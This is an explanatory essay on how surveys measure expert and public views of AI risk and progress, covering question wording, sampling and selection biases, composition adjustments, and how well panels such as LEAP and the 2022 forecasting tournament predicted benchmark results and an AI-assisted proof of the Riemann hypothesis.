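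Let q be the probability that a panellist gives to rapid progress. Let a be the share of the panel that she expects to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and b the share she expects to choose it if progress is not. The share she should expect on average is:

q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose one panellist expects all of her colleagues to recognise rapid progress if it happens and none to see it if it does not. If she thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, she answers 23%. Another panellist thinks rapid progress has only a 5% chance, but expects 80% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 20% to see it even if it does not. Her answer is also 23% (0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20%), so the institute would have reported the same probability for both panellists.

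In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal sets out this criticism in detail and doubts that many panellists did such calculations. The question, with its scenarios, ran to three and a half pages, and one respondent admitted misreading it. Some people probably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others predicted a vote, so the average combines answers to different questions.

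By 2 December the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the rapid scenario matches best. The institute defended the question, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count votes and score the predictions. It also pointed out that its main findings rested on other evidence too, and titotal agreed that an error in one of 18 questions did not discredit the rest. The simplest remedy, which titotal suggests, is to ask for the probability directly and add a question about the vote that can be scored.

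Experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe depend partly on how fast they expect AI to progress. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. If these were the only two possibilities, an expert who accepted both figures and gave rapid progress a 20% chance would put the overall risk at 3.6%. An expert who gave it a 60% chance would put the risk at 6.8%. Two experts could therefore disagree about the overall risk even if they agreed about how dangerous each kind of progress would be.

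### What the public's answers measure

Estimates from the public vary as widely with the format of the question. The college graduates' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2% or 1 in 30 million, depending on how the institute asked. In September 2026, 73% of American adults told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. They could reasonably be concerned about a 2% chance of extinction, but it is harder to see why they would worry about a chance of 1 in 30 million, so the lower figure looks doubtful as a measure of what people believe today. The comparison is weak, though, because the institute surveyed only graduates, recruited through Prolific, and AI has advanced greatly since then. Some of the 73% may also have said they were "somewhat concerned" without having thought about it before.

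The public can seem complacent or alarmist about AI, depending also on how severe an event the question describes. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The public put the chance at 35%, well below the experts' 62% and the superforecasters' 70%. In the earlier work, when everyone answered in percent, the public put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, more than five times the superforecasters' 0.38% and not far below the experts' 3%.

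Pollsters can learn more from people's estimates of the probability of a catastrophe by asking the same people about events of increasing severity with the same deadline. For example, an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 can't be more likely than one that kills at least 50 people by then, because the first is also a case of the second. Someone who gives the larger catastrophe a higher probability has probably misunderstood the question or is using numbers only to express alarm. This check can show how many people are treating their answers as probabilities, but not whether consistent answers are accurate.

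## Comparing the attitudes of experts and voters

Wording affects answers so much that comparing a survey of researchers with an unrelated poll of voters reveals little about how the two groups differ. A paired survey avoids that problem by using similar questions for both groups. Other problems remain, because the groups may have joined the survey in different ways, live in different countries or think of different things when they read "AI".

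### Voters and researchers on 18 risks

In October 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 118 authors of machine-learning papers and 396 American registered voters about 18 risks from AI, ranging from bias and loss of privacy to human extinction. Respondents rated how likely each risk was over the next decade or two and how great its impact would be. They also said how fast AI should develop and who should manage its risks.

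Voters rated the risks as more likely and more severe than researchers did, and they wanted slower development. But both groups considered existential risks less likely and more severe than the other risks, and both preferred international management of AI risks to management by national governments or companies.

The paper reports the gap in regression coefficients without stating their scale, so its size is hard to judge. The group averages are easier to interpret. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) gives the voters' averages, taken from the paper's figures. Voters put eight risks above 50%: information warfare, loss of privacy, economic instability, deterioration of knowledge, monopolies, terrorist use of AI weapons, cyberattacks, and bias or discrimination. The risks they rated highest for impact were terrorist use of weapons of mass destruction,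 the collapse of civilisation, terrorist use of AI weapons, and extinction. Only terrorist use of AI weapons appears on both lists.

Dreksler and colleagues also multiplied each risk's average likelihood by its average impact, which put information warfare, cyberattacks and terrorist use of AI weapons among the leading concerns. The resulting scores are a reasonable summary of voters' concerns but a poor guide to expected harm, because the impact scale has a maximum and cannot reflect how much worse the most extreme outcomes would be. Suppose someone gives loss of privacy a 60% chance and an impact of 3 out of 5, and extinction a 10% chance and an impact of 5. Privacy scores 1.8 and extinction only 0.5, partly because extinction's impact rating can be no more than five-thirds that of losing privacy.

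Multiplying averages also ignores how each person's ratings are related, so it understates concern when the people who think a risk is more likely also tend to think it is more severe. Suppose one voter gives a risk an 80% chance and an impact of 5, and another gives it a 20% chance and an impact of 1. The averages are 50% and 3, which multiply to 1.5, but the average of the two voters' own products is 2.1.

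Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that policies may best ease public and expert concern by balancing efforts across all kinds of large-scale risk, instead of choosing between near-term and long-term ones. The ratings give some support to this as a way to ease concern. They cannot show that spreading effort evenly would prevent the most harm, because that depends on how large each risk is and how far extra government spending would reduce it.

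### How the design could affect the gap

Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 8,000 researchers, of whom 120 (1.5%) took part. The invitation named "societal-scale AI risks" as the topic, showed that the sender had links to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre in Cambridge, and mentioned a cap on the number of respondents. AI Impacts had kept its invitation much vaguer. A researcher who considers such risks far-fetched had little reason to reply, and even less reason to reply quickly.

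If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the researchers' average ratings would be too high, and the gap with voters would look smaller than it is. Some sceptics may have replied to register their disagreement, but the invitation seems unlikely to explain why researchers were *less* worried than voters.

The voters came from an opt-in platform, where careless answers inflate estimates most when the event is unlikely. Suppose 5% of the voters set a slider at random, so that their answers average 50%, while the rest give extinction an average chance of 2%. The reported average would be 4.4%, more than double the average among the voters who answered carefully.

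All the sliders started at zero. People adjusting an estimate often stay too close to the starting point, and someone who skips a slider may leave a zero that looks like a considered answer. Starting at zero probably lowered the ratings in both groups, but it would distort the gap between them only if it affected one group more than the other. A slider with no marker until the respondent clicks would have avoided the problem.

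The survey also had no "don't know" option, which voters are more likely to need than researchers. When Pew Research Center asked adults whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, a third said they were unsure. Suppose that 25% of voters and 5% of researchers have no idea how likely some risk is, and that the rest of each group puts it at 30% on average. If the people with no idea choose 50% to express their uncertainty, the averages become 35% for voters and 31% for researchers, even though voters and researchers who have a view agree on average. If they leave the slider at zero instead, the averages become 22.5% for voters and 28.5% for researchers, so voters appear less worried than researchers.

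O'Donovan and colleagues compared views on whether AI companies should need a creator's explicit permission to train models on their work, with a similar result. In Britain, 37% of the public were in favour, compared with 47% of the academic researchers the team surveyed. But 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, about 49% of each group were in favour.

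Chance is a further difficulty. The voter sample had a design effect of 2.8, so its 396 respondents carried about as much information as a simple random sample of 141. The margin of error on a percentage is then 8.2 points instead of 4.9, if the usual formula can be trusted for opt-in respondents at all. For the 118 researchers it would be 9 points even if they were a random sample. Because both figures are uncertain, the margin on the difference between them is larger than either:

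√(8.2² + 9.0²) ≈ 12 points

Averages are somewhat more precise. If individual answers about likelihood had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible, the margin of error on the difference between two averages would be about 7 points.

The gaps go in the same direction for nearly every risk, but this consistency is weaker evidence against chance than it seems, because the same people rated every risk. A sample that happened to contain too many anxious voters would show higher ratings for all of them. The gaps therefore can't be treated as 18 independent coin tosses, which would all come up heads with a probability of about 1 in 262,000. Large gaps would still be hard to attribute to chance alone.

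The researchers and voters also differ in nationality. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recruited researchers worldwide but voters only in the United States, and attitudes to AI vary by country. In a 2022 survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of people in China and India agreed that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated, compared with fewer than 30% in most of the other countries. An international group of researchers could be more hopeful than American voters for reasons unrelated to their work. This is less certain for catastrophic risks, because AI Impacts found that researchers with a first degree from Asia gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Including only researchers in the United States would settle the point, but would leave even fewer than 118 researchers.

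Experts and voters both preferred international management, but they may still disagree about what form it should take, because that answer covered treaties, international bodies and non-governmental organisations. A person who wants a binding treaty on powerful models could choose it, and so could a person who distrusts every government and would rather rely on charities. Suppose 45% of voters pick this answer and 30% pick national government. If the 45% is split equally among the three options, each has 15%, half the support for national government.

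Another poll makes it likely that some of the preference is real. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 41% of voters preferred international regulation of AI and 24% preferred national regulation, according to Dreksler and colleagues. However, 23% were unsure, and the question included arguments for and against.

The most reliable results compare risks within a single group. Sliders that start at zero, or a sample with too many worried people, would tend to shift all of a group's ratings in the same direction, but would be less likely to reverse their order. The finding that each group rated existential risks as less likely but more severe than other risks therefore deserves more confidence than the size of the gap between the groups.

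### Disagreement about benefits, agreement about harms

Pew Research Center's much larger paired survey from 2024 found wide gaps between experts and the public on some questions and none on others. Pew questioned 1,013 experts and 5,410 adults, all in the United States, so the gaps can't be explained by the two groups living in different countries.

| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
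| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
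| Very or extremely concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Very or extremely concerned about bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

Sampling error cannot explain the 39-point gap on AI's effect on the country. The margins of error were 3.1 points for the experts and 1.6 for the public, or about 3.5 for the difference. Seventeen percent of the public expected a positive effect, but the other 83% were not necessarily pessimistic, because respondents could also say that the effects would be equally good and bad, or that they were not sure.

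Experts were far more hopeful than the public about AI in general, but they were just as worried about misinformation and bias, and almost twice as likely to expect job losses among truck drivers. Few people in either group expected AI to improve elections or news. In another comparison, Imagining the Digital Future's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions*, both groups named privacy as the area where AI was most likely to do more harm than good by 2040. The experts in that comparison came from what its organisers call a non-scientific canvass, so the agreement between the groups is only suggestive.

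British surveys show a similar pattern. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their 2024 survey of researchers with a 2023 survey of the public by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Both groups most often picked the same three items from a list of possible harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public said AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

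87% of researchers and 57% of the public thought that AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks, while 9% of researchers and 28% of the public thought the risks were greater. The 87% and 57% include people who thought the benefits and risks were equal, so they exaggerate how positive both groups were. Leaving out people who gave neither answer narrows the first gap between researchers and the public from 30 points to 24, and widens the second from 19 points to 24.

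O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading the comparison too precisely, because the researchers they surveyed worked in 92 countries and the public sample was British. They found no substantial differences on major issues between researchers based in Britain and those elsewhere, which makes country a less likely cause of the gap between researchers and the public.

A third pair of surveys separates benefits from risks more clearly. In *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) asked American scientists who had published on AI to rate the likelihood of ten possible consequences from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). A sample of 2,700 American adults had answered the same questions in 2020. Scientists and the public both gave the five harms, such as job losses and threats to personal liberty, an average rating of 4.6. Scientists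 gave the five benefits, such as better health and a stronger economy, an average rating of 4.8, while the public gave them 3.9.

The surveys were two years apart, so some of the difference could reflect a change in opinion. Pew's tracking shows that public concern changed little between 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, but it does not cover 2020.

Averages don't show how individuals combine the two judgements. An ambivalent person, who expects great benefits and great harms, can have the same balance of hope and fear as an indifferent person, who expects little of either. In 2025, Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published an analysis that sorted respondents into such types. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 41% of scientists were ambivalent, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of scientists were positive, seeing high benefits and low risks, compared with 4%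 of the public. Sceptics, who saw low benefits and high risks, made up 10% of scientists and 25% of the public.

These shares depend on the statistical method. In the 2022 dissertation, Bao used a related technique and classed 21% of the scientists as sceptics, twice the later figure, and 33% of the public. Both methods found a larger share of sceptics among the public than among scientists, and both found that ambivalence was the most common attitude among scientists. A claim that "one in ten AI scientists is a sceptic" would be much less reliable than either of these findings.

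### When experts expect more harm than the public

Other comparisons contradict the impression from Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey that voters generally consider harmful outcomes from AI more likely than experts do. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 scenarios, in fields ranging from health care and art to warfare. The experts gave the scenarios higher probabilities than the public did, but saw less risk and more benefit in them.

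Much of the contradiction probably comes from the different lists of scenarios in the two surveys. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked only about risks, whereas Brauner and colleagues also included welcome and neutral developments. An expert who expects AI to become very capable will think most of the scenarios on the second list are likely, including the good ones, without being especially worried. Public respondents who doubt that AI will do much, but dislike what they have seen of it, will give low probabilities and high risk ratings.

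How precisely a survey defines an event also matters. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked in 2026 about an AI-driven event with a stated number of deaths or cost of damage, experts again gave higher probabilities than the public. "Information warfare" has no such threshold, so a voter may count a few fake videos circulating before an election, while a researcher may count only a campaign that changes the result.

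### Which experts?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues' experts were researchers, as were most of the experts in the other comparisons. In Bao's sample, 16.5% were scientists or engineers in industry, but all of them had published. None of these surveys shows how the views of people who implement technology differ from those of voters. Bao cites a 2022 study by Jakesch and colleagues that did include people who work on AI systems. It found that these practitioners put fairness first among the values that AI should respect, while the American public chose safety, performance and privacy.

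The mix of experts in a sample can change the result considerably. Pew found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. In a sample drawn only from these two groups, the overall figure would be 56% if 80% of the experts worked at universities, and 43% if 80% worked at companies. The mix of experts alone could therefore change the gap between experts and the public by 13 points.

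A more extreme choice is to study famous people. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared 330 Americans with the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential figures in AI, 43 of whom were founders or chief executives. Three members of the team read *Time*'s interviews with the influencers, rather than surveying them, and picked out passages that expressed hopes or fears. The team concluded that the public feared losing control of AI, while the influencers emphasised regulation, "seemingly to deflect attention" from their interest in making money.

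The evidence does not support that accusation. *Time* tailored its questions to each person, and people answering a journalist's questions about policy will naturally talk about regulation. Members of the public instead responded to website prompts about their fears and hopes. Moreira and colleagues also found that academics, younger influencers and non-billionaires had views closer to the public's. This comparison among influencers is more useful because their views all came from the same kind of source, but the subgroups are small.

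### Why the groups might differ

Experts tend to attribute their disagreements with voters to differences in knowledge. If that were the main reason, experts and well-informed voters should largely agree, and experts should be less worried across the board. Dreksler and colleagues find that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, but can also be more concerned about particular risks and uses. The equal ratings of harm in Bao's data also fit poorly with the idea that ignorance makes the public fearful. If ignorance matters, it seems to have more effect on how people view AI's benefits, which researchers see in their own work and many other people do not.

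Values also influence experts' attitudes. Among the scientists Bao surveyed, conservatives saw greater benefits and smaller risks than liberals did, and scientists who followed political news closely saw greater risks. Together, all the factors Bao measured, including field of research and age, explained only about a tenth of the variation in the scientists' views.

Three-quarters of experts expect to gain from AI personally, so self-interest may explain their optimism about its benefits. It would explain this better than ignorance does. But experts also told Pew that AI would put truck drivers out of work, and they were as concerned about misinformation as the public. Experts trying to protect the field's reputation would be unlikely to give these answers.

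Some of the gap may not reflect disagreement about AI's effects. About three-quarters of each group told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs for cashiers. When asked whether AI will harm or benefit "you", a cashier who expects harm and a machine-learning engineer who expects benefit can both be right, because each is answering about their own life.

Researchers and voters may also understand "AI" differently. A researcher may think of software that helps doctors read scans, while a voter may think of the chatbot that replaced her bank's telephone line. One sign of this is that researchers and the British public shared their three most common concerns, but the fourth was worse customer service for the public and less social contact for researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that researchers probably interpret their survey's terms more technically.

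Researchers can reduce this problem by describing particular uses of AI instead of asking about AI in general. Brauner and colleagues did so with 71 scenarios and still found large differences, so different interpretations of the word "AI" are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Separating composition from disagreement

Experts and voters also differ in gender, education, age and income, all of which may be related to opinions about AI. Part of the gap between their attitudes could come from the expert group having more graduates or more men, rather than from their expertise. Demographers measure that part with a standard method that Evelyn Kitagawa set out in 1955.

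Take an invented survey in which 52% of voters but only 31% of researchers want AI development to slow down. Education differs greatly between the groups:

| | Share who are graduates | Graduates who want a slowdown | Non-graduates who want a slowdown | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 95% | 30% | 50% | 31% |
| Voters | 40% | 40% | 60% | 52% |

To find the effect of composition, give the voters the researchers' level of education but leave each voter's opinion alone. The share of voters who want a slowdown would then be:

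0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 60% = 41%

The gap shrinks from 21 points to 10. Composition accounts for the other 11, which is the difference in the share of graduates multiplied by the difference education makes among voters:

(0.95 − 0.40) × (60 − 40) = 11 points

The remaining 10 points are the gap between researchers and voters with the same level of education. Some of that gap may come from expertise, and some from characteristics the calculation leaves out, such as income or use of AI at work.

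One could also reverse the calculation and adjust the researchers to match the voters' level of education. In this example the result is the same, because education makes a 20-point difference in both groups, but with real data the two results usually differ. The reversed calculation would also rest on very little evidence, since the 5% without degrees in a sample of 118 researchers are only six people.

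In Pew's surveys, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Since the overall figure for experts was 56%, about 74% of those who responded must have been men. Among the public, 22% of men and 12% of women expected a positive effect, and the overall figure of 17% implies equal numbers of men and women.

If half the experts had been men, about 49.5% of the experts would have been positive, and the gap would have been 32.5 points instead of 39. If the public had been 74% male, 19.4% of the public would have been positive, and the gap would still have been almost 37 points. Gender composition therefore explains roughly 2 to 7 points of the gap, depending on which group is adjusted. Changing the proportions of men and women could not remove the gap entirely, because women among the experts (36%) were more optimistic than men among the public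 (22%).

The same is true of the scientists in Bao's survey, 79% of whom were men. With other factors held constant, men rated AI's benefits 0.2 points higher than women did on the seven-point scale. If gender had the same effect among the public, a share of men about 30 percentage points higher would raise the scientists' average by 0.06 points. The gap between scientists and the public on the four benefits in Bao's index was about one point.

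Education might explain more of the difference in attitudes between researchers and voters than gender does, but it is harder to adjust for when nearly every researcher has a degree. Adjusting for several characteristics together is harder still. Two genders, three levels of education and four age groups make 24 combinations, so 118 researchers would average about five per combination. Some combinations would have no researchers to compare with the voters in them.

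Whether to adjust depends on what the comparison is for. Someone who wants to know whether working on AI changes people's views should compare researchers with voters who are otherwise similar. Even then, adjusting for education could remove some of the effect in question, because studying computer science is part of how people become experts. A legislator who wants to know how far her voters are from the researchers advising her should use the unadjusted gap, because her electorate is not 95% graduates and the votes of people without degrees count equally.

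## Whether any group's forecasts track events

The gap between experts and voters does not show which group is closer to the truth. A group's answer is evidence about a risk only if the group would probably answer differently if the risk were different. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and its engineers then raise the alarm. If engineers do that for 80% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones, the alarm should raise her estimate to about 31%. If voters worry about 80% of dangerous systems and 70% of safe ones, their worry alone should raise her estimate from 10% to only about 11%.

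Nobody knows these rates for catastrophes. The nearest substitute is a group's record on questions that events have since answered.

### How many opinions a large survey contains

Averaging many forecasts cancels out errors only to the extent that people make different ones. Suppose each of n people makes an error with variance σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is then:

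σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/n. Otherwise the group is only as good as a smaller number of independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0.2, the average of 1,000 people's forecasts is about as accurate as the average of five independent people's. If a typical person is off by 20 percentage points, the average of these 1,000 would typically be off by nine points, compared with 0.6 if they were independent. Recruiting another 1,000 hardly helps, because the effective number of independent people can never exceed 1/ρ, which is five here.

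Karger and colleagues note that the usual argument for the "wisdom of the crowd" assumes that judgements are independent and unbiased. Errors correlate when people read the same papers, watch the same demonstrations or trust the same commentators. If respondents underestimate AI progress by ten points on average, surveying more people with the same bias will not correct the error.

The formula gives a statistical reason to survey people other than AI researchers. If the errors of 1,000 technology implementers were as correlated with each other as those of 1,000 researchers, but the two groups' errors were unrelated, the combined sample would count as about ten independent people instead of five. That advantage disappears if implementers get their ideas about AI from the researchers' announcements. If implementers are much less accurate, including them could make the average worse.

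### The 2022 tournament after three years

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament mixed questions about human extinction with questions about the next few years, partly to find out whether people who did well on the short-term questions held distinctive views on extinction. By September 2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions. They covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the answers with what happened.

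Experts answering questions in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, typically scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the bottom 3% of participants. This is a good reason to give the public's numerical forecasts less weight, at least on technical questions with a deadline.

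Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so their errors must have been at least partly independent. Even the median did not beat the rule that extended current trends.

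Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute looked at scores on three tests of language models (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY) and at a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
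| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results were not independent, since rapid improvement in language models contributed to all of them. If they had been, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'. The four misses are closer to one big mistake that most participants shared, and that mistake was not new. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt found the same underestimation among AI experts and superforecasters in forecasts he tracked from 2021 to 2023.

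The experts came closer than the superforecasters on AI, but this may not mean that they understood it better. They also expected faster progress in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists expect more of new technologies in general, and their AI forecasts were closer because AI happened to advance quickly.

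The institute found no relationship between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, with all correlations close to zero. With at most 169 participants, however, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance. Scores based on 38 questions also depend a good deal on luck, which tends to make the measured correlation weaker than the real one. The result makes a strong relationship unlikely but does not rule out a weak one.

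### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute surveys the same LEAP panel members roughly every month, so it can track their accuracy and how their views change. Karger and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Participants also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public participants had put unusual effort into the institute's earlier studies.

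The industry members bring the panel somewhat closer to implementers than most expert surveys. The institute looked for people who had contributed to leading AI models or worked at heavily funded AI companies. Twenty of the 76 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. These criteria would not have covered people who implement AI in other industries, such as a bank's IT manager.

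Selection is a concern here too. Employees of top AI laboratories made up 18% of the experts on the institute's original list but only 8% of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common, made up 14% of the list and 28% of respondents. Weighting for these differences barely changed the results, but it could not correct for differences of opinion between respondents and non-respondents within each group.

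The public generally expected slower progress than the experts. Karger and colleagues compared the two groups on 68 forecasts, such as the share of working hours in which Americans would use generative AI in 2030 (the median expert said 18%, the median member of the public 10%). The public predicted significantly less progress on 71% of the forecasts and significantly more on 21%. The groups' forecasts still overlapped a great deal. In random pairings of one expert with one member of the public, the expert would have predicted more progress about 58% of the time, excluding ties.

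Computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry professionals gave similar forecasts. That makes it harder to dismiss the panel's results as the view of one self-interested profession. But the four groups would also be likely to agree if they all relied on the same information, in which case surveying all of them would be little more informative than surveying one. The industry members did not share the short timelines of the people who run AI companies, several of whom predicted that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029.

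Early results suggest that the panel's initial forecasts, like the tournament's, were too low. In the fourth wave, conducted in November and December 2025, the institute asked about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader noted below the post that this was five problems out of 15, so each problem was worth almost seven percentage points. Even so, the system reached the experts' 2030 forecast about five years early.

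The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a similar miss in the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute asked respondents to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI system could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

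The same wave repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. The question used a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

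A forecaster who expects to raise her estimate next year should raise it now. Good forecasts should therefore move down about as often as they move up, and a long run of upward revisions would show that people were reacting too slowly to the evidence. In the eighth wave, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level, which is only slight evidence of slow reactions. The missed benchmarks are better evidence that the panel's expectations were too low.

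The questions in later waves will generally take longer to check. The ninth wave covered catastrophes, cybercrime and the weakening of democracies. The tenth, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* summarises, covered the benefits of rapid AI progress, such as a ten-year rise in life expectancy. If progress is not rapid, those forecasts can never be checked.

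### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven mathematical problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In its second survey wave, LEAP asked participants for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the other six by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025.

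| Deadline | Lowest quarter of experts: at most | Median expert | Highest quarter: at least | Highest tenth: at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| End of 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| End of 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 95% |

The other groups gave similar answers. For 2030, the median superforecaster said 20.5% and the median expert 20.4%. The public's forecasts were also close to the experts' for all three dates, although few members of the public can have known much about the mathematics.

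Fourteen months after the survey closed, AI helped to solve one of the six remaining problems, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with the company's AI model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026, as Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

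However, under the full terms in Karger and colleagues, the answer to LEAP's question is yes only if there are credible reports from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution, so the existence of a proof is not enough. If humans found the solution with help from AI, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it.

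In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, lists the Clay Institute's conditions for recognising a solution. The solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians worldwide must generally accept it. If LEAP applies those conditions, the Riemann proof cannot count before late 2028, so the answer for 2027 will be no. The answer for 2030 could still be yes, but the Poincaré conjecture took seven years from publication to recognition, and a similar wait would extend past 2030. LEAP's terms can also be read more loosely, since they mention a report that a solution "has been found" and not the award of the prize, so an early statement from the Clay Institute might be enough.

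Many respondents seem to have missed the two-year rule or read it loosely. Under the strict reading, a yes for 2027 required someone to publish a solution by the end of 2025, less than four months after the survey closed. Mayland put the chance at 2%, while half of the experts put it at 10% or more.

The effect on people's scores could be perverse. LEAP rewards accuracy with scoring rules of the same family as the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. If someone believes the probability is q but states p, the score she should expect is:

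q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She does best by setting p equal to q, so the rule rewards honesty. If the 2027 question resolves to no, the median expert's 10% would score an almost perfect 0.01, even though Alpöge and Claude's proof appeared more than a year before the deadline. If the 2030 question resolves to yes, the median expert's 20% would score 0.64, and Mayland's own forecast of 40% would score 0.36. A person who knew nothing and said 50% would score 0.25.

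A single event cannot refute a forecast of 20%, because things with a 20% chance happen one time in five. The proof is stronger evidence that experts underestimate AI when considered with the Olympiad and programming results, which also exceeded their expectations. Asking more groups would not have helped in this case, since experts, superforecasters and the public all gave similar answers.

A more accurate forecast does not prove that the forecaster reasoned well. Mayland's forecast for 2030 was twice the median. He said the biggest influence on it was a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Later press coverage suggested that this was the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The November 2026 proof concerned a different problem and came from a different company.

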